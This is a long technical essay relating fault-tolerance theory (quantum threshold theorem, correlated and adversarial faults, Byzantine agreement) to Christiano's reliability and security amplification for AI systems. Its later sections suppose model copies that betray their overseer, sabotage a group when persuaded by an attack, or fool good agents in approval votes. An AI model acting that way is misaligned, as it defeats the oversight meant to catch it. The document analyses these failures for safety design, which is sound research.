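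The simplest fault-tolerant gates are transversal, meaning that each qubit in one block interacts only with the corresponding qubit in another. A fault can therefore damage at most one qubit in each block. No code allows every necessary gate to be transversal. For the others, the machine prepares helper states in advance. It can test these thoroughly because, unlike the data, they are known states.

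If panels of model copies replace the blocks, a transversal design would let each copy read only the answer of the copy in the same position on the other panel. A discussion in which every copy reads every other copy's reasoning is more like the single helper qubit, because one persuasive mistake can reach the whole panel. Discussion may still help if it corrects more mistakes than it spreads, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

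### Codes inside codes

A fault-tolerant gadget for a one-error code fails only if at least two of its operations are faulty. Suppose that each operation fails with probability p, and that the gadget, together with the correction steps before and after it, contains A pairs of operations. The probability that both operations in any particular pair fail is at most p², so the gadget fails with probability at most

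p₁ = A·p².

About 140 operations make roughly 10,000 pairs. With A = 10,000, encoding helps if p is below one in 10,000.

Squaring the error rate once is not enough for a very long computation. Concatenation repeats the step by treating each encoded qubit as if it were a physical one and encoding it again. The second level gives A·(A·p²)², or A³p⁴. Multiplying both sides of the first formula by A gives A·p₁ = (A·p)², so each level squares the quantity A·p. After L levels, the failure rate per gate is at most

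p_L = (1/A)·(A·p)^(2^L).

The following figures use A = 10,000:

| Levels of coding | Starting from p = 0.00001 | Starting from p = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.02% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.04% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.16% |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 2.6% |

These are upper limits on the failure rate. In the right-hand column the limit grows, so the argument no longer guarantees any benefit, although the real machine might do better. The true threshold is therefore at least 1/A, and it can be higher because, for instance, many pairs of faults are harmless. By counting only the harmful pairs for a seven-qubit code, Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill proved that the threshold is at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, or about one fault in 37,000 operations.

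The number of operations grows much more slowly than the error rate falls. If each level replaces one operation with 100, three levels multiply the number of operations by a million. Starting from p = 10⁻⁵, three levels are enough to run ten billion gates with a 1% chance of failure. A fourth level multiplies the number of operations by another 100 and allows 10¹⁸ gates with the same chance of failure. Starting near the threshold, 1/A, requires far more operations. If p is 90% of the threshold, it takes eight levels to reach a failure rate of 10⁻¹², which multiplies the number of operations by 10¹⁶.

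Under the quantum threshold theorem, noisy operations can carry out any quantum computation with as little error as the designer wants, provided that every operation's failure rate is below the threshold and the noise meets certain conditions. For a computation of N operations, the noisy version needs at most N times a fixed power of log N. Aliferis and colleagues credit the theorem to Aharonov and Ben-Or, whose full account is *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*; to Kitaev; and to Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, who wrote *Resilient Quantum Computation*. The proofs by Aharonov and Ben-Or and by Kitaev use codes that correct at least two errors. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek gave a criterion for codes that correct one error but didn't fully prove it, and Aliferis and colleagues later supplied the proof.

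Estimates of the threshold vary widely with the code and the method. By 2009 the best proven value was 0.1%, and simulations by Knill suggested up to 5%, more than a thousand times the figure for the seven-qubit code. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold of the surface code, a popular choice for experiments, at 0.1% to 1%. It compares current error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% per physical qubit with the 10⁻⁹ or less that useful large computations may require. In early tests on quantum chips, encoding has reduced errors.

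The theorem also places conditions on the machine. It must operate on many qubits at once, because data waiting for correction keep decaying. It also needs fresh qubits throughout the computation, because correction moves disorder from the data into them. The classical computer that processes the syndromes must be reliable too. If it is as noisy as everything else, the final answer is wrong with probability around ε, for the same reason that a noisy last gate limited von Neumann's circuits.

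### Why the remaining errors have to obey the same rules

The derivation of p_L applied the formula A·p² to the first level and then to the second, which is valid only if failed gadgets behave like failed operations. IBM Quantum's *Threshold theorem*, an introductory lesson, uses the same shortcut and warns that errors in the encoded computation may not fit the original noise model.

Even when faults are independent, the failures they cause one level up are correlated. Consecutive gadgets share a correction step, and two faults in that step can make both gadgets fail. If the fault probability p is 10⁻⁵ and the shared step contains 1,000 harmful pairs of locations, both gadgets fail together with probability about 10⁻⁷. If they failed independently, each with probability 10⁻⁶, the figure would be 10⁻¹². The kind of error a failed gadget makes can also depend on damage left by earlier gadgets,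 so failures far apart in the computation may be correlated.

The solution is to start from a weaker assumption that still holds at each successive level. Gottesman uses the joint-fault bound, called local stochastic noise, under which the probability that all operations in any given set of k fail is at most p^k. Independent faults satisfy this bound, and so do many correlated ones.

Take k gadgets that do not overlap. For all of them to fail, each must contain a pair of faulty operations. There are at most A^k ways to choose one pair from each gadget, and each choice picks out 2k operations, which all fail with probability at most p^(2k). The probability that all k gadgets fail is therefore at most

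A^k · p^(2k) = (A·p²)^k.

This is the joint-fault bound with A·p² in place of p, so the same argument applies at the second level and every level after it. Aliferis (2007), in *Level Reduction and the Quantum Threshold Theorem*, built a simpler proof of the theorem around this step.

Consecutive gadgets overlap in a shared correction step, so the proof needs one more rule to avoid counting the same faults twice. When the later gadget fails, the proof assigns the shared step to it alone, and the earlier gadget counts as failed only if it still contains too many faults without that step. Two faults in the shared step therefore count as one failure, and two counted failures require two separate pairs of faults.

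The joint-fault bound limits how often faults occur together, but not which errors they cause. Gottesman suggests imagining an adversary who chooses the most damaging error at each faulty place and coordinates the errors across places. The proof still works because the code corrects any error in a small enough number of places. But this adversary cannot make a particular set of operations fail more often than the bound allows. A common-cause fault that disables many operations at once can violate the bound even if it is rare.

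### One level of coding and one round of amplification

A round of amplification with a correction step resembles one level of coding. The model calls correspond to physical operations, and a vote corresponds to error correction. The corrected group of calls then acts as a single, more reliable component in the next round. If the resemblance were exact, a group with A harmful pairs of calls would turn an error rate of p into A·p², and each further round would square A·p again.

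The first difference is distillation. A concatenated computer keeps every level running at once, so the number of operations multiplies with each level. Distillation replaces the whole group with one model call, which is far cheaper but can add mistakes. If it adds them at a rate η, one round gives

p' = A·p² + η.

When η is below 1/(4A), repeated rounds can settle at a steady error rate, much as von Neumann's repeated votes do. With A = 10,000 and η = 10⁻⁵, the rate settles at about 1.13 × 10⁻⁵, provided it starts below about 8.9 × 10⁻⁵. A steady rate would be enough to sustain any number of rounds. But the rate cannot fall below η, so extra rounds cannot produce the rapid fall to 10⁻¹² that extra levels of coding produce.

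A is also less certain in amplification. An engineer can count the pairs of operations in a gadget, and the count is the same at every level because every level uses the same designs. In amplification, the overseer decides how to split each question, and if later rounds use larger groups for harder questions, A rises and the threshold falls. An encoded gate also performs the same operation as the gate it replaces, whereas an amplified group is supposed to do something that no single member can. Some of the group's errors may therefore come from how it splits the problem, and a vote on the sub-answers would not find them.

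The most serious mismatch is in the joint-fault bound. In a concatenated computer, two separate gadgets rarely fail together because different physical faults cause their failures. After distillation, the copies in the next group share any wrong answers that their model has learned. In the example above, two copies given the same question would then fail together with a probability of about 1.13 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the bound requires the square of that number, which is almost 90,000 times smaller. Starting each copy with a clean context is something like supplying fresh qubits, since it removes mistakes the copy picked up from earlier messages but leaves those in the model's weights.

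The formula p' = A·p² + η therefore applies to amplification only if something makes the copies in each new round fail on different questions.

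## Theorems for correlated and adversarial faults

Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, but many threshold proofs do not require full independence. Gács's proof for a self-repairing line of cells and the quantum proofs both assume that any given k components all fail with probability at most ε^k.

Pippenger's model of noisy gates allows one kind of dependence that meets the bound. As *A Phase Transition and Stochastic Domination in Pippenger's Probabilistic Failure Model* describes it, a gate's chance of failing may depend on which earlier gates failed, as long as it never exceeds ε. The chance that k particular gates all fail is then at most ε^k, because it is a product of k factors that are each at most ε. A network that is reliable against every such pattern of faults stays reliable if its gates fail less often than expected. Hajek and Weller's formulas rely on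 a known error rate, so they are not guaranteed to stay reliable in that case.

Majority voting also works well under the joint-fault bound. Let S be the number of wrong copies among n, and let t be any positive number. Expanding (1 + t)^S gives one term t^k for every set of k wrong copies. There are C(n, k) possible sets of that size, and all the copies in a given set are wrong with probability at most ε^k, so the average of (1 + t)^S is at most (1 + tε)^n. Independent copies with error rate ε give exactly that average. The chance that at least half the copies are wrong is therefore at most (1 + tε)^n / (1 + t)^(n/2), and the best choice of t turns this into

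(4ε(1 − ε))^(n/2).

If ε is below one half, the bound shrinks exponentially as n grows. With n = 21 copies and ε = 10%, it is about 0.002%.

### A cause that all the copies share

A common-cause fault makes many copies fail together. Suppose that several copies read the same document before they answer a question, and that one time in a thousand a mistake in the document makes all of them wrong. Otherwise each copy is wrong 0.9% of the time, independently of the others. A single copy is then wrong about 1% of the time, and the majority of three is wrong with probability

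0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.12%.

Five copies reduce this to 0.1007%, and no number of copies gets below 0.1%.

These copies violate the joint-fault bound at an ε of 1%, because any ten of them fail together at least 0.1% of the time and the bound allows only 10⁻²⁰. Raising ε to about 3.3% satisfies the bound for pairs, and about 10% satisfies it for triples, but groups of ten need about 50%, and at that rate the voting formula no longer gives any protection.

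The damage from common-cause faults in a long computation depends on how often they can recur. If each of 1,000 steps has its own 0.1% chance of a common-cause fault, the computation has at least one such fault 63% of the time, however many copies vote at each step. If the only common cause is a bad instruction at the start, it makes 0.1% of runs fail, and a threshold theorem can still apply to the other 99.9%.

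### Questions that are hard for every copy

Copies can fail together even when no event connects them, because some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee analysed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), which concerns programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a copy fails on input x. Once the input is fixed, the copies fail independently, so two copies both fail with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is

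E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two copies fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as Knight and Leveson later found with real programs.

Suppose copies fail 90% of the time on 1% of inputs and 0.1% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is about 1%, the same as in the common-cause example. But two copies fail together 0.81% of the time, which is 81 times the rate for independent copies. A majority vote among three copies barely helps, because on a hard input the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time.

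| Copies voting | Independent faults | Common cause | Uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.97% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.99% |
| Limit | 0 | 0.10% | 1.0% |

With uneven difficulty, five votes do slightly worse than three. As more copies vote, the majority settles on whichever answer is more likely for that input, so the error rate approaches the share of inputs on which the wrong answer is more likely. Voting can therefore make a model almost perfectly accurate even if it is wrong on 40% of its attempts at every question, but may not improve a model that is wrong only 1% of the time overall.

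The calculation treats every question as having one right and one wrong answer. When there are many possible wrong answers, the most common answer can be right even if most copies are wrong, because their mistakes may differ. This helps when copies make different mistakes on an arithmetic problem, but not when they share a popular misconception.

Different methods may do better than copies of one method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to this case. If methods A and B have failure probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), they fail together with probability

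E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative when one method tends to do well where the other does badly. If each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, with no overlap and the same failure rates as before, they fail together only 0.0019% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. Amplification would also benefit from methods with different hard inputs, but copies that differ only in their random sampling all have the same θ.

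### How many independent votes the copies are worth

A common way to summarise correlated votes is to ask how many independent votes they are worth. Let ρ be the correlation between two copies' errors, which is 0 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if the copies always fail together. The share of wrong copies among n then varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent copies. With a ρ of 0.1, for instance, 100 copies are worth about nine. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies vote.

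In the common-cause example ρ is about 0.10, so the copies are never worth more than about ten independent votes. With uneven difficulty ρ is about 0.81, and the limit is 1.2 votes.

This number describes how much the vote share varies, and it can badly mispredict how often the majority errs. Nine independent copies with a 1% error rate produce a wrong majority about once in 80 million votes, but the common-cause copies do so at least once in a thousand. The formula can also be too pessimistic. If copies fail 40% of the time on half the inputs and never on the others, ρ is 0.25, and by the formula they are equivalent to at most four independent votes. But a majority vote over enough copies removes nearly all of their errors, because each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every input.

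Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated the limit for a particular model of how language models err on true-or-false questions. Each language model has a hidden score on each question, made up partly of a factor common to all the models and partly of its own random noise, and it answers wrongly if the score falls below a cutoff. If every model has accuracy α, then even with unlimited models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate is

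Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this formula ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, so it can't be swapped with the correlation between errors used above. With 80% accuracy and a ρ of 0.5, the limit is about 12%. It is again the share of questions on which a wrong answer is more likely than a right one.

Turkmen and colleagues also proved that picking the most accurate models is the best strategy when their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model with different weaknesses may be more useful.

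### Faults that an adversary places

An adversary may control which components fail, when they fail and what they output. Control over the output alone is the easiest to withstand, and Aliferis and colleagues proved their threshold for this case, in which faults occur at random places but an adversary chooses the damage they do.

Faults are much more dangerous when an adversary chooses where they occur. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) contrasts random faults that satisfy a probability bound with a limited number of faults that an adversary can put anywhere. In a circuit with 10,000 gates, a random fault rate of 1% produces about 100 faults spread across the circuit. An adversary allowed 100 faults can corrupt the answer with just one, at the gate that produces it. Theorems about adversarial faults therefore have to limit more than the overall fault rate.

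An adversary who can choose the question may not need to place any faults. In the uneven-difficulty example, the adversary would pick one of the 1% of inputs that are hard. On such an input, a single copy fails 90% of the time, a majority vote of three fails 97% of the time and a majority vote of five fails 99% of the time, so voting makes the attack more reliable. Security amplification therefore needs something other than a majority vote among copies with the same weakness.

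**Byzantine agreement.** *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how participants can agree when some of them lie. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and up to f of the n participants, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. The adversary chooses the traitors and their messages, and can have a traitor send different messages to different participants. But it cannot choose more than f traitors, block messages between loyal participants, or disguise who sent a message.

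Three participants cannot tolerate even one traitor. Suppose one lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other reports receiving an order to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and did order the other lieutenant to retreat, that lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

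With four participants, each lieutenant can compare the order he received with what the other two lieutenants report and follow the majority. In general, n participants can reach agreement despite f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. If participants can sign their messages, so that nobody can change an order while passing it on, agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

In an amplified AI system, ordinary software could collect one answer from each copy and count the votes. A treacherous copy could then no longer tell different things to different copies, and with f treacherous copies, 2f + 1 copies in total would be enough for an honest majority. Limiting f is harder. If something in the question causes a model to betray its overseer, it will probably have the same effect on most of the copies, so f may be close to n. Even honest copies can agree on a wrong answer.

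Gál and Szegedy (1995), in *Fault Tolerant Circuits and Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, let an adversary choose a small fixed fraction of the gates at each level of a circuit and make them faulty. The limit at each level stops the adversary from placing all its faults near the output. They showed how to build small fault-tolerant circuits for functions that depend only on how many input bits are 1. These circuits have to be right only on inputs that are not close to an input with the opposite answer, because the adversary can corrupt some of the gates that read the input, and the rest of the circuit can then receive the same values for two nearby inputs.

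A loose guarantee is worth very little for some functions, such as parity. Changing any one input bit reverses the parity, so every input string is next to one with the opposite answer and the guarantee covers none of them. The network-defence task has a similar problem. If one suspicious line in a million-line log is enough to reveal an attack, a circuit of this kind could tell a clean log from one with many suspicious lines, but an adversary could hide a single suspicious line from it.

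Schulman's *Coding for Interactive Communication* (1996) deals with two parties who exchange messages over a channel that an adversary can tamper with. The adversary may change any symbols, up to 1/240 of the total, but the parties' calculations are always correct. Encoding each message separately doesn't work, because the adversary can concentrate all its changes on one early message, and the rest of the conversation will then be based on a misunderstanding.

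Schulman's solution makes each symbol depend on everything its sender has said so far. If two possible conversations diverge, their encodings differ in a large share of the symbols that follow. An early misunderstanding therefore becomes easier to notice as the conversation goes on, and the parties can go back to the last point at which they agreed. This lengthens the conversation by only a constant factor. If a chain of model calls passes along only its latest result, later calls cannot discover where the chain went wrong.

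Braverman and Rao (2011), in *Towards Coding for Maximum Errors in Interactive Communication*, raised the tolerable fraction of corrupted symbols to just under 1/4, using a larger alphabet. When the parties speak equally often, a quarter of all symbols is half of what one party sends. An adversary who changes that many can make two different messages from that party look equally plausible.

Methods for protecting conversations from errors can also protect formulas, because each path through a formula corresponds to a conversation between two parties. Yael Kalai, Lewko and Rao used this connection in *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (2012). In a short-circuit error, a gate passes on one of its inputs instead of computing its output. An adversary who has seen the formula and its input can choose which gates fail and which input each one passes on, but can corrupt only a limited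 fraction of the gates on each path from an input to the output. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko, Gelles and Yitayew, 2019) raised that fraction to 1/5 and showed that tolerating more would make the formulas grow exponentially.

Fractions this large are possible because a short-circuited gate can only output one of its inputs. If both inputs are right answers to the same question, the output is too. A model call that may only select one of the answers it receives is similarly restricted, whereas a call that writes a new answer can introduce an error that none of its inputs contained.

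### Correlated noise in quantum computers

Noise in a quantum computer may affect many qubits at once. The original threshold proof by Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*, covered correlations that decay exponentially. Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, extended the theorem to correlations that decay more slowly. In their model, any two qubits can interact constantly with each other and with their surroundings, and the surroundings can retain a memory of past events indefinitely.

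"Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Long-Range Correlated Noise" (Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, 2006) proves that arbitrarily long quantum computations are possible if, for each qubit, the strengths of its unwanted interactions with all the others add up to less than a small constant. In D dimensions, the number of qubits at distance r grows like r^(D−1), so this total stays bounded in a machine of any size if the interactions weaken faster than 1/r^D. On a flat chip, interactions that fall off as 1/r³ weaken fast enough, but those that fall off as 1/r² do not.

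The proof shows that this noise obeys a quantum version of the joint-fault bound, which limits the combined size of the faulty contributions instead of their probability. A single interaction can damage two qubits, so r faults may need only r/2 interactions. The effective ε is therefore about 4.6√η, where η is the total interaction strength for one qubit. Interactions among three qubits replace the square root with a cube root. By the same reasoning, a cause that can affect only a few components at a time raises the effective fault rate but leaves a threshold in place, while a cause that can affect every copy, however many there are, removes the threshold.

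The proven threshold for η is only about 10⁻¹⁰. Aharonov and colleagues call this discouraging but probably much too pessimistic, since the proof assumes that all the harmful contributions reinforce one another.

### Kalai's objection and the replies

Gil Kalai has argued since 2005 that real quantum noise may violate the assumptions of the threshold theorem. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, Kalai (2026) restates his main conjecture and describes it as still open. The conjecture is that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, meaning that neither has a complete description of its own, there is some chance that noise completely randomises both of them together. For strongly entangled pairs, this chance should be about as high as when a gate acts on the two qubits directly.

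Kalai's example uses three qubits. The first interacts with the second, the second interacts with the third, and the machine then measures the second. This leaves the first and third entangled, although they never interacted with each other. If each of the two gates independently randomises its pair with probability t, then in the standard model the part of the noise that randomises both end qubits has weight t², which is 0.0025% when t is 0.5%. Kalai predicts a weight close to 0.5%.

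Error correction needs large entangled states in which most pairs of qubits have not interacted for a long time. If nearly all these pairs can still fail together at a rate near t, many qubits will sometimes fail at once. Kalai proves this for a simple case in which, for every pair, the probability that neither qubit fails is 1 − t and the other three outcomes each have probability t/3. The probability that at least a quarter of the qubits in a large machine fail at once is then at least about 2t/9. If t is 1%, this is about 0.22%, whereas it would be vanishingly small if failures were independent. Spencer and colleagues explain the quantum Singleton bound, which implies that no quantum code can guarantee to correct errors on a quarter of its qubits.

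The theorem is ordinary probability theory, so it also applies to copies that vote, but it guarantees very little about majorities. In this example, the correlation between two failures is close to one half, which makes any number of copies worth about two independent votes. Even so, for odd n, the chance that more than half of n copies fail can be as low as 4t/(3(n + 1)), or about one in 75,000 for 1,001 copies and a t of 1%. The majority could therefore be right almost always with the same pairwise figures, so testing copies two at a time cannot show how well voting will work.

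Preskill (2012), in *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing*, replied to Kalai and other sceptics with a more general theorem that allows noise to act on any number of qubits together, as long as it weakens quickly enough as the groups get larger and the qubits get further apart. In one version, the noise acting on a given qubit as part of a group of k must have total strength at most α^k, with α below about 10⁻⁵. That allows about 10⁻¹⁰ for pairs and 10⁻¹⁵ for triples. Preskill challenged sceptics to explain why no engineer could build a machine that meets this condition. Kalai accepts that the condition would rule out his conjecture, but considers such rapid decay the physically doubtful part of the model.

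Another objection is that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai answers that the physical processes that create entanglement may also unavoidably create correlated noise. His position is coherent, but he has no mechanism that would produce such noise, and he says himself that the conjecture alone was not a reason for people to change their minds about quantum computers.

Kalai and Greg Kuperberg proved that fault tolerance can survive very general forms of noise that spread from qubit to qubit. Kuperberg thought this result answered Kalai's scepticism. Kalai drew the narrower conclusion that the correlations he had proposed could block quantum computing only if they extended backwards as well as forwards in time.

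A related proposal, Conjecture C, is that there is a limit to how complicated the entanglement in a noisy quantum computer can become. Steve Flammia and Aram Harrow offered a counterexample based on W states, a family of entangled states that they considered physically plausible. Kalai (2022) replied in *Conjecture C Still Stands* that their argument was incomplete.

Experiments could test the main conjecture with only three or four qubits by comparing direct and indirect ways of entangling a pair. Nobody can observe the noise directly, so experimenters would have to infer it by preparing many different inputs and measuring the outputs, while allowing for errors in both steps.

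Kalai could still be right even if a circuit's overall accuracy falls with each added gate as it would under independent errors. Overall accuracy estimates how often no error occurs, not how many qubits fail together when one does. Similarly, the overall success rate of a chain of model calls does not show how many calls fail together.

Kalai once proposed a similar rule for classical systems, that correlated signals always have correlated noise, but he now notes that ordinary computers provide simple counterexamples. So even if he is right about qubits, it doesn't follow that model copies that agree on right answers must also agree on wrong ones. Whether they do depends on their training and the questions they face, and researchers can measure this directly.

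## The argument for carrying redundancy over to amplification

In October 2016, Christiano proposed a correction step for iterated amplification, which he called reliability amplification. He thought it essential for any version in which each new model imitates the previous group, because reliability would otherwise fall with every round. He thought it less necessary when the new model learns from rewards, since an overseer who fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01.

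### Three agents and a vote

The proposal starts from an agent that almost always behaves well. A policy is a rule for how an agent responds to anything it observes, and a benign policy is, roughly, one that never works against the people it serves. Christiano calls an agent ε-close to benign if its policy is within ε of a benign policy in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in how likely the two policies are to produce any given behaviour.

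One can picture this as a random draw that produces a benign agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The aim is to combine several draws into a group of similar capability that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε. As in the quantum threshold proofs, an adversary may do whatever is most harmful, but it can't make the other draws bad.

Christiano's procedure draws three agents. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the three proposals, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

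If all three agents are good, the group does something good. If two or more are bad, the group fails, but this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, which is tiny when ε is small. The difficult case is a single bad agent, which happens with probability about 3ε. If the group chose at random in that case, the bad proposal would win a third of the time and the overall failure rate would be back to about ε. So the scheme depends on whether the two good agents can recognise each other's proposals.

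Approval voting makes this easier because good agents often propose different things. If each agent could vote only for its own proposal, the vote would be a three-way tie. With approvals, each good agent can support both good proposals, so each of those gets at least two votes and the bad proposal gets one.

Let q be the probability that the bad proposal wins against two good agents. The group then fails with probability

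3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³,

or about 3qε + 3ε². Suppose that good agents always approve each other's proposals, but that the bad proposal fools each of them 10% of the time, independently. If it fools one, all three proposals have two votes and the bad one wins a third of the time. If it fools both, it wins outright. That makes q equal to 18%/3 + 1%, or 7%.

| Chance that one bad agent wins (q) | Group failure rate when ε is 1% | Group failure rate when ε is 0.01% |
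|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (random choice) | 1.01% | 0.01% |
| 7% | 0.24% | 0.0021% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.000003% |

In the right-hand column, agents who never make a wrong judgement improve reliability more than 3,000-fold. Agents who are fooled 10% of the time improve it about fivefold, and a smaller ε would not increase that improvement. Christiano suggests repeating the procedure to get larger improvements. If each group of three acts as one agent in a larger group of three, and q stays at 7%, a thousandfold improvement takes five layers of voting and 243 agents.

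Redundancy is harder to maintain over a sequence of actions. Suppose three agents are planning a transit system and each starts with a different overall design in mind. They might first vote to buy land for a tunnel, though only the agent that proposed the purchase fully understands its purpose. If that agent later fails, the other two can't carry on with the plan, so the group has lost its redundancy.

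Christiano answers that the agents would have to build a shared private state, a set of notes and plans that would let any of them continue the work as well as the original agent could. Alternatively, each pair could build one, if the third agent could arbitrate between the two after a later failure. This is a strong requirement, because an agent needs time to explain its whole plan and the others have to be able to follow it.

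### How rare bad agents have to be

Christiano did not calculate a threshold, but his assumptions imply one. Suppose that capability amplification combines b agents and multiplies the error rate by b, and that correction then turns an error rate of x into c·x². A model with error rate ε produces a group with error rate bε, and correction brings this to

ε' = c·(bε)² = c·b²·ε².

A full round improves reliability only if ε' is less than ε, which requires

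ε < 1/(c·b²).

For groups of ten (b = 10) and a vote among three in which good agents always recognise each other (c = 3), the threshold is 1/300, or about 0.33%. These are the error rates after successive rounds on either side of it:

| Full rounds | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 0.0027% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.00002% | 8.5% |

The formula has the same form as the one for codes inside codes, with c·b² in place of the number of harmful pairs. It leaves out any mistakes that distillation adds, and such mistakes would stop the left-hand column from falling so far.

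Voting on the sub-answers before combining them reduces errors more than voting afterward. If three agents vote on each of the ten sub-answers first, the error rate after a round is b·c·ε², and the threshold rises to 1/(c·b), or 1/30. Both orders use 30 agents, but from a starting error rate of 0.1%, voting first leaves an error rate of 0.003%, ten times lower than voting last. Lyons and Vanderkulk's computer gained from voting after every module for a similar reason. Christiano's implementation of ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification, also votes first.

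Imperfect judgement can remove the threshold. If q, the chance that a lone bad agent wins a vote, is above zero, a round that ends with a vote multiplies small error rates by about 3qb. When 3qb is one or more, no starting error rate is low enough. For groups of ten, a threshold exists only if a lone bad agent wins fewer than one vote in 30. If it wins 7% of votes, each round roughly doubles the error rate. A second layer of voting would cut the factor from 2.1 to about 0.44, but it would need nine agents instead of three.

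Christiano expected correction to work more like this, dividing the error rate by some constant, than like the ideal case in which it squares it. He also expected it to cost capability. He therefore gave a weaker condition for the whole process to make progress. Let capability amplification add Δ′ to the agent's capability and multiply its error rate by R′, and let correction subtract Δ from its capability and divide its error rate by R. Cancelling an increase of R′ takes log R′/log R correction steps, which cost Δ·log R′/log R in capability. The agent comes out ahead if this is less than Δ′, or equivalently if

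Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, suppose a round of capability amplification adds three units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while each vote lowers capability by one unit and makes failures five times rarer. Cancelling the tenfold increase takes 1.43 votes per round on average, so the agent gains about 1.57 units per round with no loss of reliability. If each vote made failures only 1.25 times rarer, the agent would need more than ten votes per round and would lose over seven units. The agent breaks even if each vote makes failures about 2.15 times rarer.

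Christiano argues that if correction does square the error rate, progress is almost guaranteed for small enough ε, because several rounds of capability amplification can make up for the capability lost in one correction step while multiplying the error rate only by a constant. This is true, but the starting error rate has to fall quickly as each correction requires more rounds of amplification. With b = 10 and c = 3, two rounds per correction lower the threshold from 1/300 to 1/30,000, and three rounds lower it to 1/3,000,000. The human and the training process also have error rates, which limit how small ε can be. A method might therefore satisfy the condition in theory but have a threshold too low for any real model to meet.

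Christiano called the weaker condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". It is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of capability, and the answer depends on the units chosen unless both steps are measured on the same scale.

### How agents differ from redundant circuits

Unlike logic gates, agents may have many acceptable answers. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent that picks among the 100 at random. Three copies would give three different answers about 97% of the time, so there would usually be no majority. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree on one, no procedure can push the failure rate below 1%. His agents therefore talk before they vote, even though this gives a bad agent a chance to mislead the others.

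The agents also need similar abilities. In an extreme case, a draw might usually produce a friendly human but occasionally produce a malicious superintelligence. Two humans deliberating with the superintelligence are unlikely to outvote it, because it can probably persuade them.

Smaller gaps in ability matter too. A bad agent that cannot get its own proposal adopted can still choose between the two good proposals by approving one of them. Good agents of equal ability can counter this by preferring the better proposal, but a much smarter adversary could choose one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. For this kind of failure, voting may be worse than using a single agent, because a group of three is about three times as likely to include a bad agent as a single draw.

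The third difference is time. Triplicating a circuit requires more hardware but doesn't make the individual gates less reliable. If agents have a day to answer and spend half of it criticising one another's proposals, however, they have only half a day to think about their own. Christiano did not know whether anything could offset this loss.

### Questions that turn every copy bad

A commenter pointed out that the proposal assumes a small chance of failure on every input, which rules out cases like the earlier example with uneven difficulty. Christiano agreed that he was assuming this. His definition requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs, so ε covers only failures unrelated to the question.

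The same reader asked why the agents would ever fail at random if they start with questions so simple that they always behave well, and amplification preserves this good behavior. The objection has some force for trained models, because a lasting defect in the weights would affect every copy. But random sampling can still produce an occasional bad answer, and voting is a reasonable remedy for that.

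Christiano treats the other failures as a separate problem, security amplification. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating. A clever argument might convince a copy to sabotage the group, and showing the same argument to ten copies would convince all ten. He proposes splitting each question into pieces that are too simple to contain an attack.

The argument requires some measure of a question's complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy, and let k₀ be the level below which questions are too simple to split further. If k₀ is less than k_A, the group can split any dangerous question until every piece is below k_A and therefore safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than k_A. Building groups out of groups should raise this minimum complexity again, until no attacker can find an attack.

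To split questions this far, Christiano uses meta-execution, in which no copy sees anything as complex as the whole question. One copy might decide whether "[a]" was a cause of the Great Depression, where "[a]" stands for an event described elsewhere. Another copy would handle the sub-question "when did [a] happen?"

**Measuring complexity.** Christiano imagines asking a careful, well-meaning person to pick a question at random. If the person picks question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is

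k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

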